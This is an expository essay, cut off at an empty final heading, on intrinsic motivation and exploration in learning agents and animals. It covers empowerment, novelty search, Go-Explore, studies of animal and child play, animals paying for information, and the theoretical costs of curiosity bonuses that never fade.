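Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. Its formula is

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

where I is the number of bits that the next state S′ carries about the action A, and the agent uses whichever mix of actions makes this largest. A rat at a junction with four sound corridors can choose among four certain outcomes, which is 2 bits. If the floor is so slippery that it slides into a random corridor whatever it does, its empowerment is 0. Static has no value to such an agent, because its actions do not affect the picture. But the formula also does not reward going anywhere new.

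In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared empowerment with novelty and information gain in a small grid containing slippery ice and deadly lava. Their first agents had a fixed representation of their position and learned only the outcomes of their moves. The agent seeking information gain discovered the most, but it kept trying to predict the ice and often slid into the lava. The agent seeking empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent that maximised the sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death.

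The second group of agents learned their own world model, a compressed representation of the scene together with predictions about it, and this changed how the drives behaved. The novelty bonus counted visits to states in the agent's representation, which kept shifting as the agent learned. Places it had already visited therefore counted as new, and the agent could earn the bonus without going far.

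The agent seeking information gain now fixated on walls that moved at random. This seems to be a fault in how information gain was approximated. The approximation compared what the model predicted with what it inferred after seeing the picture, and that difference need not disappear for a truly random event. True information gain would fade once the agent had learned how random the walls were.

Empowerment kept agents in a safe, open area when the world was predictable, but made them roam when it was not, because they had to keep moving to stay in control. Mantiuk and colleagues then tested all the agents on new layouts with a task reward. Novelty and information gain had prepared agents better for predictable worlds, and empowerment for unpredictable ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally did as well or better. The grids were small, but the results show why no single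 bonus is likely to be best throughout, since a bonus's effect depends on the surroundings and on the agent's model, which is still changing.

### Deceptive problems

Deceptive problems, like noise, can trap a learner. In these problems, steps that seem to bring the goal closer lead away from any solution. Suppose food lies just behind the wall at the end of a blind alley. A rat that always reduces its distance to the food will enter the alley and stay there, because the real route first takes it further away.

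Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built mazes like this to compare two ways of evolving the neural networks that steer a simulated robot. Goal-directed search kept and varied the networks whose robots finished nearest the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that this method discards the robots that have begun to take the roundabout route, so the population often ends up in a blind alley. Novelty search ignores the goal and keeps the networks whose robots finish somewhere new:

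novelty(x) = average distance from x to the k nearest earlier finishing points

A later replication, *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), set k at 15, so a robot's score was its average distance from the 15 nearest points. If hundreds of robots have already finished in the blind alley, another that finishes there scores almost nothing. A robot that finishes in an unvisited corridor, with an average distance of 4 metres, scores 4.

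In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and goal-directed search in 3. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found the same pattern in an even more deceptive maze. Goal-directed search failed in all 100 runs, novelty search succeeded in 48, and a method that rewards unexpected behaviour succeeded in 67. Ignoring the goal was not enough by itself, since random selection also failed in every run.

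Novelty search depended on the maze's walls to limit where robots could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could finish anywhere in the open space outside, and every such place counted as new. Novelty search then seldom found the goal and did hardly better than goal-directed search. Its success also depended on the choice to compare robots by where they finished. If Lehman and Stanley had compared wheel speeds instead, the search could have produced endless new ways of driving without any robot leaving the first corridor.

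### Remembering where to return

In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet, with Lehman, Stanley and others, argued that exploration bonuses have two further weaknesses. The first is that an agent may not return to places it has only partly explored. Suppose two new corridors lead off a junction. The agent explores part of the right-hand one, then explores the left-hand one until nothing there is new. The near end of the right-hand corridor is now familiar, so no bonus leads the agent back to the unexplored part. The second weakness is that an agent heading for a distant frontier may never get there, because the random actions it takes to explore knock it off a long route that requires precise actions.

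Go-Explore keeps a list of places the agent has reached and how it got there. For Atari games, it represents each place as a shrunken, greyscale version of the screen. The program picks a place from the list, returns to it without exploring on the way, takes random actions from there, and adds any new places it finds. Afterwards a neural network learns to follow the best routes reliably, even when the game disturbs its actions.

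Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about five times the 2018 score. With extra knowledge of the game, such as the character's position, it averaged over 650,000. It returned to places by loading a saved game, which a robot in a real building cannot do. A version published in 2021 could learn to travel back instead. Go-Explore gives the agent no reward for novelty and does not need to foresee what lies beyond a frontier. But its rule for choosing where to return still somewhat resembles a curiosity drive, because it favours places the program has seldom chosen before.

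### Making the intrinsic objective basic

In all these methods, exploration serves the task, at least in the designer's view. The maximum occupancy principle reverses this. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), it treats rewarding states as a means to continuing to live and explore. The 2022 paper that proposed it, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space*, gives the agent no external reward at all. The agent tries to keep its future actions and situations as varied as possible:

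V = E Σ γᵗ · [H(A | sₜ) + β · H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term measures variety in the agent's actions, and the second measures unpredictability in what follows them. The factor γ discounts the future, and β weights the second term.

Suppose that β is 0, γ is 0.9, and an agent wandering freely chooses evenly among four actions, which is worth 2 bits a step. It will starve after three more steps unless it walks straight to food, which takes three steps and leaves it no choice of action. For simplicity, one meal lasts forever. Wandering until it starves is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 bits, since a dead agent gets 0 from then on. Walking to the food is worth nothing for three steps and 2 bits a step afterwards, or 14.58 bits after discounting. The agent therefore goes to eat, although it gives food no intrinsic value.

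*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, a 2026 review, turns this into a general theory of behaviour. Particular goals, such as reaching a certain well, serve temporary drives such as thirst, which in turn serve a single intrinsic objective. The review treats several other theories as variations on the same formula. A negative β roughly gives empowerment, because the agent prefers predictable results. A large β roughly gives information gain if the states are the agent's beliefs. With a positive β and ordinary states, the formula directly rewards unpredictable events, so the agent would again be somewhat drawn to the noisy television.

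The review argues that an agent maximising ordinary rewards would end up repeating a few patterns, whereas healthy animals keep exploring after they have eaten and drunk. It cites rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food. But these animals could have a drive to explore alongside hunger and thirst. An agent with several rewards need not become repetitive if what it finds rewarding changes with its hunger and recent behaviour. Sorg's bird kept moving through its corridors even though it planned for a fixed internal reward.

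The review also argues that a single objective prevents an infinite regress, in which every goal needs a higher goal to determine when it applies. A fixed rule for weighing hunger against curiosity would also prevent the regress, and natural selection could have produced one.

An agent also needs considerable foresight to treat food purely as a means. If the agent in the example looked only three steps ahead, walking to the food would be worth 0 and wandering 5.42, so it would wander until it starved. A hunger that made food rewarding in itself would prevent this. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot see everything about their situation. These agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs. But computing their policy means considering every belief they could hold,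 which becomes impractical in all but small worlds.

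## What play costs animals and children, and what it gives them

Biologists have followed young animals in the wild, sometimes for decades, to find out whether play helps them survive or breed. The results differ a good deal between species.

Observers once identified play by whether an animal seemed to be having fun, according to *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*. Most researchers now use five criteria from the biologist Gordon Burghardt, listed in *Play in Elephants*. A kitten pouncing on a ball of wool meets all five because the pouncing has no evident use at the time, the kitten does it voluntarily and with apparent pleasure, its movements are exaggerated, it repeats them, and it is not under stress. The first criterion rules out only a use that an observer can see at the time, so play may still bring a benefit months later.

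In *Play*, Schulz (2025) loosely defines play as "the willing pursuit of seemingly unnecessary costs in pursuit of idiosyncratic ends". A child who walks home along the top of a wall has chosen a harder route than she needs. Such choices make play unusually good evidence of a drive, because a child who wanted only to get home would take the pavement.

### Rival explanations

When Lynda Sharpe finished a thesis on wild meerkats in 2005, researchers had proposed more than 30 functions for play. The best known is practice. Karl Groos argued in the 1890s that young animals play to exercise skills they will need as adults. A later version, called training for the unexpected, holds that play prepares an animal for surprises, such as losing its footing, rather than for any particular movement. Other researchers think a playing animal is testing its own strength or finding out what objects do.

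Some explanations give play no such function. In Burghardt's surplus resource theory, well-fed young animals play because they have time and energy that they cannot put to serious use. Play might also be a by-product of something else that evolution favoured. Schulz gives the example of dolphins that blow bubbles to catch fish and may keep blowing them when there are no fish around.

These explanations are compatible. Play could have begun as a way to use up spare energy and later become useful practice, and chasing may serve a different function from handling sticks.

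### How poor practice can still be worthwhile

A difficulty for the practice theory is that a real hunt should teach an animal more about hunting than a game does, and may also produce a meal. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) models when an animal should play anyway.

In the first version, a young animal divides its spare time between foraging, playing and resting. It has 200 steps to store enough energy to breed, and its mother feeds it for the first 50. A step of foraging improves its skill at avoiding predators with probability 0.8, and a step of play with probability 0.5. Play also uses more energy. But a predator kills a complete novice with probability 0.005 per step of foraging and only 0.0002 per step of play.

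With these figures, an animal that foraged throughout the first 50 steps would have about an 18 per cent chance of being killed by a predator, even allowing for its growing skill. If it played instead, the chance would be about 1 per cent, and it would finish with about a quarter of the maximum skill. The best policy is to play in all its spare time before weaning and mostly forage after that.

The result depends on play being much safer than foraging. The animal plays for at least a twentieth of its spare time only if foraging is about six times as risky for a novice as play. In a second version, where play makes the animal better at catching food, the animal must also start out as a very poor hunter and get enough milk to live on while it learns.

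Mallpress and Špinka found these policies by reasoning backwards from the end of the animal's youth, as in the box game. A fawn can't do that calculation, but it will behave in much the same way if it likes to run about when it is safe and well fed, and likes this less as it grows up. The model assumes that running about makes a fawn better at escaping, so it does not show that this is true.

### What play costs

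*Sex-Specific Variation of Social Play in Wild Immature Tibetan Macaques, Macaca thibetana* reports that play takes up as much as 18 per cent of an infant's day and 10 per cent of a juvenile's in the mammals it surveys, which include meerkats, wolves and several primates.

Play also takes energy. In *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002) gave some wild meerkats extra food for 48 weeks, and these animals played more than twice as much as meerkats that got none. The researchers established that the extra energy contributed to the increase, which was not simply a result of the fed animals spending less time foraging. They concluded that play was costly and must therefore be adaptive.

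The experiment supports the first conclusion indirectly, since it measured how much the animals played, not how much energy they used playing. The second conclusion is weaker, because an animal that plays mainly when it has energy to spare may lose little by playing, and Burghardt's surplus resource theory predicts the same response to extra food.

Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, found that young Assamese macaques that played more actively acquired motor skills sooner but grew more slowly. Males played more than females and also grew more slowly, and the young monkeys kept playing in seasons when food was short, according to Pod Academy's *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*. These findings are hard to explain if play uses only spare energy, because the monkeys should then have stopped playing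 before their growth suffered.

An animal absorbed in play may also fail to notice danger, and Mallpress and Špinka cite Harcourt's 1991 study of South American fur seals as evidence of this. Their assumption that play is the safer activity may be wrong for such species.

For chimpanzees in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, the danger of play seems to be infection. In *The Price of Play*, Kuehl, Elzner and colleagues (2008) analysed up to 23 years of records from two communities. Infants played most at about two and a half years old, when they had nearly seven playmates on average, compared with fewer than three in their first year. Their death rate also peaked at that age, as it did just after birth and around weaning, where the causes are more obvious.

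Deaths also came in cycles. When an outbreak killed several infants, their mothers conceived again at about the same time, and a large group of births followed about a year later. Outbreaks became more likely again when these infants reached the most playful age. Kuehl and colleagues also found that when fruit was plentiful, infants played more and a larger share of deaths came in clusters, as one would expect if play spreads disease.

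The samples were small, and some of the danger from play may be recent. Two human respiratory viruses had caused outbreaks in these chimpanzee communities, and infant deaths rose about fivefold after the animals became used to researchers. A liking for play that did little harm before people arrived could have become much more dangerous since.

### Whether playful animals do better later

The best evidence that play helps animals survive comes from brown bears. Fagen and Fagen (2009), in *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*, found that young bears observed at Pack Creek in Alaska from 1985 to 1994 were more likely to survive to independence if they played more. Differences in the bears' condition, litter size, the salmon supply and their mothers' characteristics did not fully explain this.

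The strongest evidence linking play to later breeding success comes from *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins* (Holmes, Krützen and colleagues, 2024). Young males in Shark Bay, Western Australia, play at the manoeuvres that adult males use to gain access to females. Those that spent more time doing this fathered more offspring as adults. The finding draws on 28 years of observation and 32 years of genetic and other data, according to Discover's *Dolphins Who Practice Courtship When Young Reproduce More as Adults*. The young males often play with their future allies, so they may be learning to work together.

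In meerkats, by contrast, Sharpe (2005) found in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* that play fighting did not improve later fighting. Winning fights matters a great deal to meerkats because a dominant pair does nearly all the breeding in most groups. But meerkats that won the dominant position had played no more often as youngsters, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated. Playmates were no less aggressive to each other, and meerkats that played more did not stay longer in the group or contribute more to it. Meerkats that left to found a new group together had not played together unusually often.

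Littermates make a good comparison because they share a mother and grow up in similar conditions. Sharpe concluded that play is unlikely to provide these benefits in any mammal, and suggested that it promotes growth of the brain's cortex instead. The dolphin study is one reason to doubt so broad a conclusion. Another is that young animals may need a certain amount of play but gain nothing from more. If every young meerkat plays enough to learn the basic moves, how much each one plays will not predict which ones win.

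Schulz describes a 1980 study by Tim Caro in which kittens raised without toys became just as successful at hunting as kittens raised with them. This counts against the idea that cats need toys to learn to hunt, though kittens without toys can still play by chasing their tails or their siblings.

The evidence from pigs is mostly negative too. *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* found that pigs that had play-fought with many partners got fewer skin wounds in a later contest with one opponent. Other measures of a pig's place in the play network did not predict its wounds. With so many measures tested, one positive result could easily be due to chance.

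### What correlations leave open

A healthy cub may have more energy to play and also be more likely to survive, even if playing doesn't help it. The bear study tried to rule this out by adjusting for the cubs' condition, but adjustment accounts only for differences the observers measured. A young dolphin with good companions may play more and later father more offspring because the companions help him, whether or not he learned anything from playing.

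Sharpe argued on the blog Mainly Mongoose (2011) that negative results are in some ways more useful than positive ones. If playful meerkats had won more fights, she could have said only that play might have helped. Because they didn't, she felt sure that meerkats do not use play to become better fighters. This goes too far, because play could improve fighting even if playful animals don't win more often. Weak animals might play more to catch up, for example, and end up no better than strong ones that played less.

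Sharpe explained in Natural History that researchers could not test the effects of play in wild meerkats by stopping some from playing and comparing them with the rest. Even in captivity, nobody had managed to stop young mammals playing without disrupting their lives so badly that later differences could have many causes. Researchers can increase play by supplying food, as in the meerkat experiment, but food also changes growth and health.

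### Play compared with deliberate practice

Even if play improves a skill, an animal might improve faster by drilling it. Mallpress and Špinka acknowledge that "play" in their model could equally stand for deliberate training, and they can only speculate about why animals play instead. Prey struggles and ground is uneven, so practicing varied movements may prepare an animal better than repeating one perfect movement. Varied play may also exercise several abilities at once, or lead the animal to invent actions that no drill would include.

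None of the animal studies tests this by comparing play with practice of the same skill. Such a comparison would need care, because a person who practises deliberately usually knows which skill will be needed, and a kitten presumably does not. But natural selection could have given kittens a liking for repeating one exact pounce, which would not require foresight either. So a kitten's limited foresight can explain why it needs some kind of drive, but not why that drive produces behaviour as varied as play.

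Infants learning to walk show how much experience unplanned activity can provide. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* reports that children aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. Their walking improved greatly after their first steps. The study did not compare them with infants drilled in walking, so it does not show that play was the best way to get this practice.

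### What children explore

Older babies are selective about what they investigate. In a 2015 experiment that Schulz describes, 11-month-olds saw toys apparently break the laws of physics. They tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float. Each action was a sensible test of the law that the toy had seemed to break. In other experiments, children explored longer when the evidence they had seen left them more uncertain.

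This fits the idea that play helps children learn, but it covers only some of what they do. Schulz doubts that an eight-year-old chasing a pretend monster round the kitchen is learning anything of value about monsters or kitchens. She and Junyi Chu have suggested that people enjoy inventing arbitrary problems because any problem, however silly, gives them something to plan and form hypotheses about, though Schulz calls this speculative. A 2013 review that she cites found only thin evidence that pretend play improves language, self-control or social skills. Guided play, in which a teacher plans the activity to bring out a particular idea, seems especially likely to help children learn.

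### Children, adults and programs in one game

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared 26 children aged 8 to 12, 24 adults and several learning programs in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which players gather materials, build tools and must find food and water to survive. People played for up to 20 minutes, without a score or instructions about what to achieve. Each learning program had a million steps. Two received only exploration bonuses, and a third received points for the game's achievements and for staying healthy.

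Adults discovered more than the children on most measures, and more than both programs with exploration bonuses on every measure. The program with points earned about as many achievements per game as the adults. But the programs needed more than a hundred times as much experience as people to reach similar scores.

The children matched the adults on information gain. Lidayan and colleagues estimated this from how often a player had tried each action in each situation. The first try counts for about 0.69, the second for about 0.41, and later tries for progressively less. An action that does nothing therefore counts as much as one that produces a new tool, which may be why this measure did not predict how many achievements people reached. The variety of situations they encountered and their empowerment, or control over the game, did predict it. The children's average may also be slightly inflated,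 since more children than adults stopped early, while the game was still new.

Children often planned as they played. About 21 per cent of their remarks to themselves expressed a goal, such as getting meat, compared with 10 per cent for adults. Children who voiced goals more often also reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. However, only ten children talked enough to be included, and the most engaged children may have both talked about goals more and played better. Still, a person can play a game for its own sake and plan carefully within it.

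### Childhood as a time to explore

Alison Gopnik argued in 2020 that childhood helps resolve the conflict between exploring new options and exploiting the best one already known, because it lets a species explore first and exploit later. Adults feed and guard children, so children can make mistakes with less risk, and they have a long time ahead in which to use what they learn.

In a bandit problem, trying an unknown option is worth more when there is more time left to use what is learned. Suppose an untried lever pays either 1 on every pull or nothing, with equal probability, and another lever always pays 0.8. With ten pulls left, trying the unknown lever first gives an expected total of 8.6, compared with 8 from the safe one. With two pulls left, it gives 1.4, compared with 1.6. A child whose liking for new things starts strong and weakens with age can explore more when young without counting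 the years ahead.

Some of the animal evidence fits this proposal. Orangutans almost completely stop playing alone around weaning, at six or seven years old, according to *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*. They keep playing with objects longer at Suaq, where adults use sophisticated stick tools. Meerkats also play more when food is secure. But the chimpanzee evidence shows that parental protection can fail, and the studies of meerkats and kittens found no later benefit in the skills they tested.

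Adults explored better than children in the game Crafter, but this is weak evidence against the proposal. Adults had more general knowledge to draw on, and because there was no score to collect, they had little reason to stop exploring and exploit what they knew.

A fairer test would use a learning trap. Suppose red berries are bitter on low bushes and sweet everywhere else. Someone whose first red berry is bitter may avoid all red berries and so never discover the mistake. If Gopnik is right, children should escape such traps more often than adults, because they keep trying things that have disappointed them. That would not make the adults irrational, since even Kolter and Ng's ideal planner can stay in a trap when further tests seem likely to lose more than they gain. A bad result also matters less to a child whose parents provide food.

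## What is lost when a strategy is valued whether or not it is useful

An agent that buys clues because it likes clues will also buy them when they lead nowhere. Suppose that in the game with four boxes the prize is present only with probability p, and that the second clue also shows whether it is there. An agent that always buys both clues pays 2 every time and gains 4 when there is a prize, so its average result is

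4p − 2

The short-sighted planner with a bonus of 1.2 per clue behaves this way at every value of p. The table compares it with two planners that know p and have no bonus.

| Agent | p = 0.9 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always buys both clues | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Plans one clue ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Plans two clues ahead | 1.6 | 0 |

At p = 0.2, the first agent cannot tell from its own reward that it is making a loss. The internal reward it tries to maximise is −1.2 + 2.4 = 1.2, so by that measure it is doing well.

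Changing the size of the bonus would not solve the problem. At either p, the one-step planner values the first clue at 0, so it needs a bonus above 1 to buy the clue in the good game, and the same bonus makes it buy the clue in the bad one. Paying the bonus only for the first clue helps a little. The agent can judge the second clue for itself, and at p = 0.2 that clue is worth 0.8 but costs 1, so the agent stops after one clue and loses 1 instead of 1.2.

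### When the gains outweigh the losses

Suppose that a share f of the games have p = 0.9 and the rest have p = 0.2. Always buying both clues earns 1.6f − 1.2(1 − f) on average, which is positive if f is above 3/7. More generally, a drive pays if

f · G > (1 − f) · L

Among situations that trigger the drive, f is the share in which the strategy is useful. G is the average gain that the agent would otherwise miss when the strategy is useful, and L is the average loss when it isn't. Situations that don't trigger the drive don't count, so a rat that is curious only about new corridors loses nothing from its curiosity in a maze it knows.

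The drive is a good substitute for planning only if the agent can't tell useful situations from useless ones. If half the games are of each kind, the drive earns 0.2 per game. A two-step planner that can see p earns 0.8, because it skips the bad games. A planner that can't see p has to treat every game as having p = 0.55, so it also earns 0.2. But if good games become rare enough, this planner, unlike the agent with the drive, can work out that the clues lose money on average and stop buying them.

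A visible sign of which games are good would help the short-sighted agent too. If all the games with p = 0.9 took place in red rooms, an agent that liked clues only in red rooms would also earn 0.8. How much an agent loses by having a drive therefore depends largely on how specific the drive's trigger is.

### Useless clues and neglected tasks

A drive can continue after there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the agent has both clues and knows where the prize is, but can still buy more clues at 1 each and get a bonus of 1.2 for each one. It can open the box now for 4, or buy another clue first and expect 4.2 in internal reward. It faces the same choice after each purchase, so it keeps buying clues, losing 1 each time, and never opens the box. A bonus for information gained would prevent this, as it does in theory with the noisy television.

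Seeking real information can also distract an agent from its task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) points out that the policy with the highest total of task reward and bonus need not have the highest task reward. If one policy earns 10 from the task and no bonus, and another earns 8 from the task and a bonus of 3, an agent that adds the two will choose the second and earn 2 less from the task. More training does not remove this loss, because the second policy is the best one for the combined reward the agent is maximising.

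### Birds that give up food for information

A drive may also persist after the conditions that made it useful have gone. The most extreme evidence comes from *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), in which wild-caught starlings chose between two lit keys. When a bird pecked the informative key, the key changed to one of two colours. The first colour, which came up 20 per cent of the time, meant that food would arrive in ten seconds, and the second meant that none would. The other key also changed to one of two colours, but food followed each of them half the time. The birds couldn't use the information, because they had to wait out the ten seconds even when they knew that no food was coming.

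By the end of ten sessions, the six starlings chose the informative key 99.9 per cent of the time and so gave up 60 per cent of the food they could have had. Pigeons had shown the same preference at the same odds. When Vasconcelos and colleagues lowered the chance of food on the informative key to 10 per cent, the starlings still chose it and lost 80 per cent of the food they could have had. At 5 per cent their choices varied, and at zero they switched to the other key.

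The starlings understood the odds. When they could choose between the colours directly, they usually picked the one that meant certain food over those that meant an even chance, and hardly ever picked the one that meant no food. Timing mattered a great deal. When the informative key showed the result only after the ten seconds had passed, another group of starlings almost always chose the key that gave more food.

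Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the preference makes sense in natural foraging. A predator that sees its prey escape can give up the chase and look for something else, so it never has to wait for food it knows won't come. Birds may not have evolved to treat such waiting as a loss, because they don't experience it in the wild.

In their model, a predator spends time s searching and time t chasing. Leaving out the time it takes to eat, prey that it catches with probability p yields food at a rate of

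p / (s + t) if it must finish every chase

p / (s + p·t) if it can abandon a hopeless chase at once

If a chase lasts ten seconds and we ignore search time, the informative prey (p = 0.2) yields 0.1 items per second and the other prey (p = 0.5) yields 0.05. The informative prey therefore looks twice as good, as it seems to have looked to the starlings.

But searching also takes time. If each search lasts 25 seconds, the pause between trials in the experiment, the informative prey yields about 0.007 items per second and the other about 0.014. With these odds, the informative prey is the better choice only if a search takes less than about 3.3 seconds. Being able to abandon a chase is therefore not enough to make the starlings' preference a good one. To explain the preference, Vasconcelos and colleagues also point to how animals learn, arguing that they compare two options without counting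 the search time common to both. They also think that wild birds mostly meet prey one at a time, so a bias in choosing between two at once would seldom do much harm.

It's also uncertain that the birds want information as such. They may be attracted to the colour that means food and pay little attention to the colour that means none. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review the evidence and find some for each view. Pigeons do not seem to work for signals of only bad outcomes, which suggests that they want good news. But Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested starlings with a colour for the absence of food and none for its arrival, and those birds came to prefer the informative key just as strongly. Rats, mice, monkeys and people share the preference, while a study of goldfish found no sign of it. If pigeons want only signals of food, then the misfiring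 drive that makes them lose food is not curiosity.

### What monkeys and people will pay

Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys give up water to learn the result of a gamble early, even though the water comes no sooner. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys still chose the gamble with the early result when its prize was up to 25 per cent smaller.

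In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave people and monkeys nearly the same task, so we can compare how much reward each gave up for information. The 565 people chose between gambles that each had four possible payouts in one-cent coins. Some gambles revealed the payout, and others added it to the person's winnings without showing it. People gave up an average of 1 cent to see the result, or 17 per cent of the average payout. One of the four monkeys gave up 16 per cent in juice.

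People paid part of this price for something other than information. They paid 1.06 cents when the payout was uncertain, and 0.72 cents when all four possible payouts were the same, so there was nothing to find out. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach them. Only the difference, about a third of a cent, clearly reflects a wish to resolve uncertainty.

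In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal chances. While people waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over one by one. They could choose cards that predicted the result or cards that meant nothing. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which people paid only if they won. In the first experiment, 40 people chose the informative cards on 44 per cent of trials and gave up 2.9 per cent of their winnings. Always choosing them would have cost about 11 per cent, so most people wanted the information but limited how much they paid for it. A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 better than one in which they care only about money.

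In an experiment reported in *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), forty participants watched coin flips in which each side was worth a different number of points. To learn which side was worth which, they had to accept a burst of heat on the forearm. They won the points whether or not they accepted the heat, and refusing it did not shorten the trial. They accepted even the most painful heat nearly half the time, and accepted heat more often when the two amounts were further apart. The researchers had set the heat below what each person could tolerate, so even the highest level was unpleasant but harmless.

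People can be curious about rounds of a game that are already over. *Counterfactual curiosity* describes a game in which people pump up a balloon for points and lose everything if it bursts. Afterwards, some are willing to give something up to learn how far they could have pumped.

These experiments show that people want information they can't use, but they don't show that this does people much harm, since only a few cents or a few seconds of heat were at stake. The starlings lost a far larger share of what was on offer. However, Bennett and colleagues never charged more than a quarter of the prize for information, so their experiment could not have shown people giving up as large a share as the starlings did.

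### Why guaranteed exploration ends badly

Some mistakes in exploring are final. An agent that wastes money on clues can play again, but a young chimpanzee can die of an infection it caught from a playmate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores enough to guarantee good results eventually cannot also stay safe in a world where destruction remains possible.

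The guarantee is asymptotic optimality, which means that in every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best still available from where it is. This is weaker than it may sound, because an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as it can there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real world can keep them close to 1 forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.

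Suppose an agent often passes a cliff. It has jumped onto a ledge below three times, gained nothing, and never jumps again. In one possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, a fourth jump would bring the maximum reward forever. In that world the agent would fall far short of the best available reward each time it passed the cliff, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal in every possible world, it has to jump again and again for as long as it keeps passing the cliff. The same argument applies to any other course of action that a program could specify.

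Now suppose that each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving n jumps is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below 1 per cent after 500 jumps and tends to zero. The agent can survive indefinitely only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen. A robot or a person out in the world who lost every means of self-destruction would probably lose most other abilities too. But under the theorem, an agent in a world that somebody has made thoroughly safe would also count as incapacitated.

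The theorem applies to any agent with the guarantee, whether it explores from a drive or from calculation. It doesn't apply to an animal that permanently gives up on things that have hurt it, because that animal lacks the guarantee. The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent with a short life may die of something else first. The danger comes from exploration that never completely stops, and many drives are too weak to sustain that.

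An ideal planner can avoid the danger because it may decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the planner thinks both equally likely. If it weights each reward at 90 per cent of the one before, trying the second lever at the start is worth 0.5875 a step, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. But if it tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the lever will ever give a reward at only about 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the planner never tries the lever again and, if the lever starts giving 1 at step 101, misses that reward for the rest of its life.

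Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and needs the mentor less and less. The agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, because the mentor may never try some useful things. It is also only as safe as the mentor, who has to know the dangers or at least avoid them by habit.

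### Bonuses that fade

If a drive does harm by continuing too long, the obvious remedy is to let it weaken. Suppose the bonus for a clue starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a hundred games at p = 0.9. By then the one-step planner may have learned that having two boxes left is worth 2.6, in which case it will keep buying clues without the bonus. At p = 0.2, it can learn that this position is worth nothing, and it stops buying once the bonus has faded. In both cases it ends up choosing as well as the two-step planner.

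Letting the bonus fade works only for an agent that can learn what the bonus was making up for. Sorg's forgetful bird could not, so it needed its bonus all its life. The world must also stay much the same. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.9 after the bonus has faded, the agent won't find out about the change, because it no longer buys clues.

Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about random exploration. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, but it can still miss rare events. If an opportunity is open only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent's chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These add up to 1, so even if the agent runs forever, it will explore at the right moment only once on average. If exploration faded more slowly, the agent would catch this opportunity but could miss a rarer one.

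### Bonuses under a constraint

A designer can also keep the bonus but forbid the agent to give up task reward for it. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* proposes that the agent maximise task reward plus bonus, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy without a bonus. At p = 0.9, buying both clues satisfies this rule because it earns 1.6, the most any policy can earn. At p = 0.2, the best task reward is 0, so the rule excludes a policy that loses 1.2.

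The agent doesn't know the best possible task reward, and if it did, it would have little need to explore. The proposed method therefore turns the constraint into an adjustable penalty and estimates that reward as the agent learns. If the estimate is too low, the agent can again neglect the task to pursue the bonus. The constraint also rules out any curiosity that lowers the final task reward, even if the designer would have valued what the agent learned. It applies to the agent's final policy, so it doesn't prevent accidents during learning.

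### Shaping rewards that cancel out

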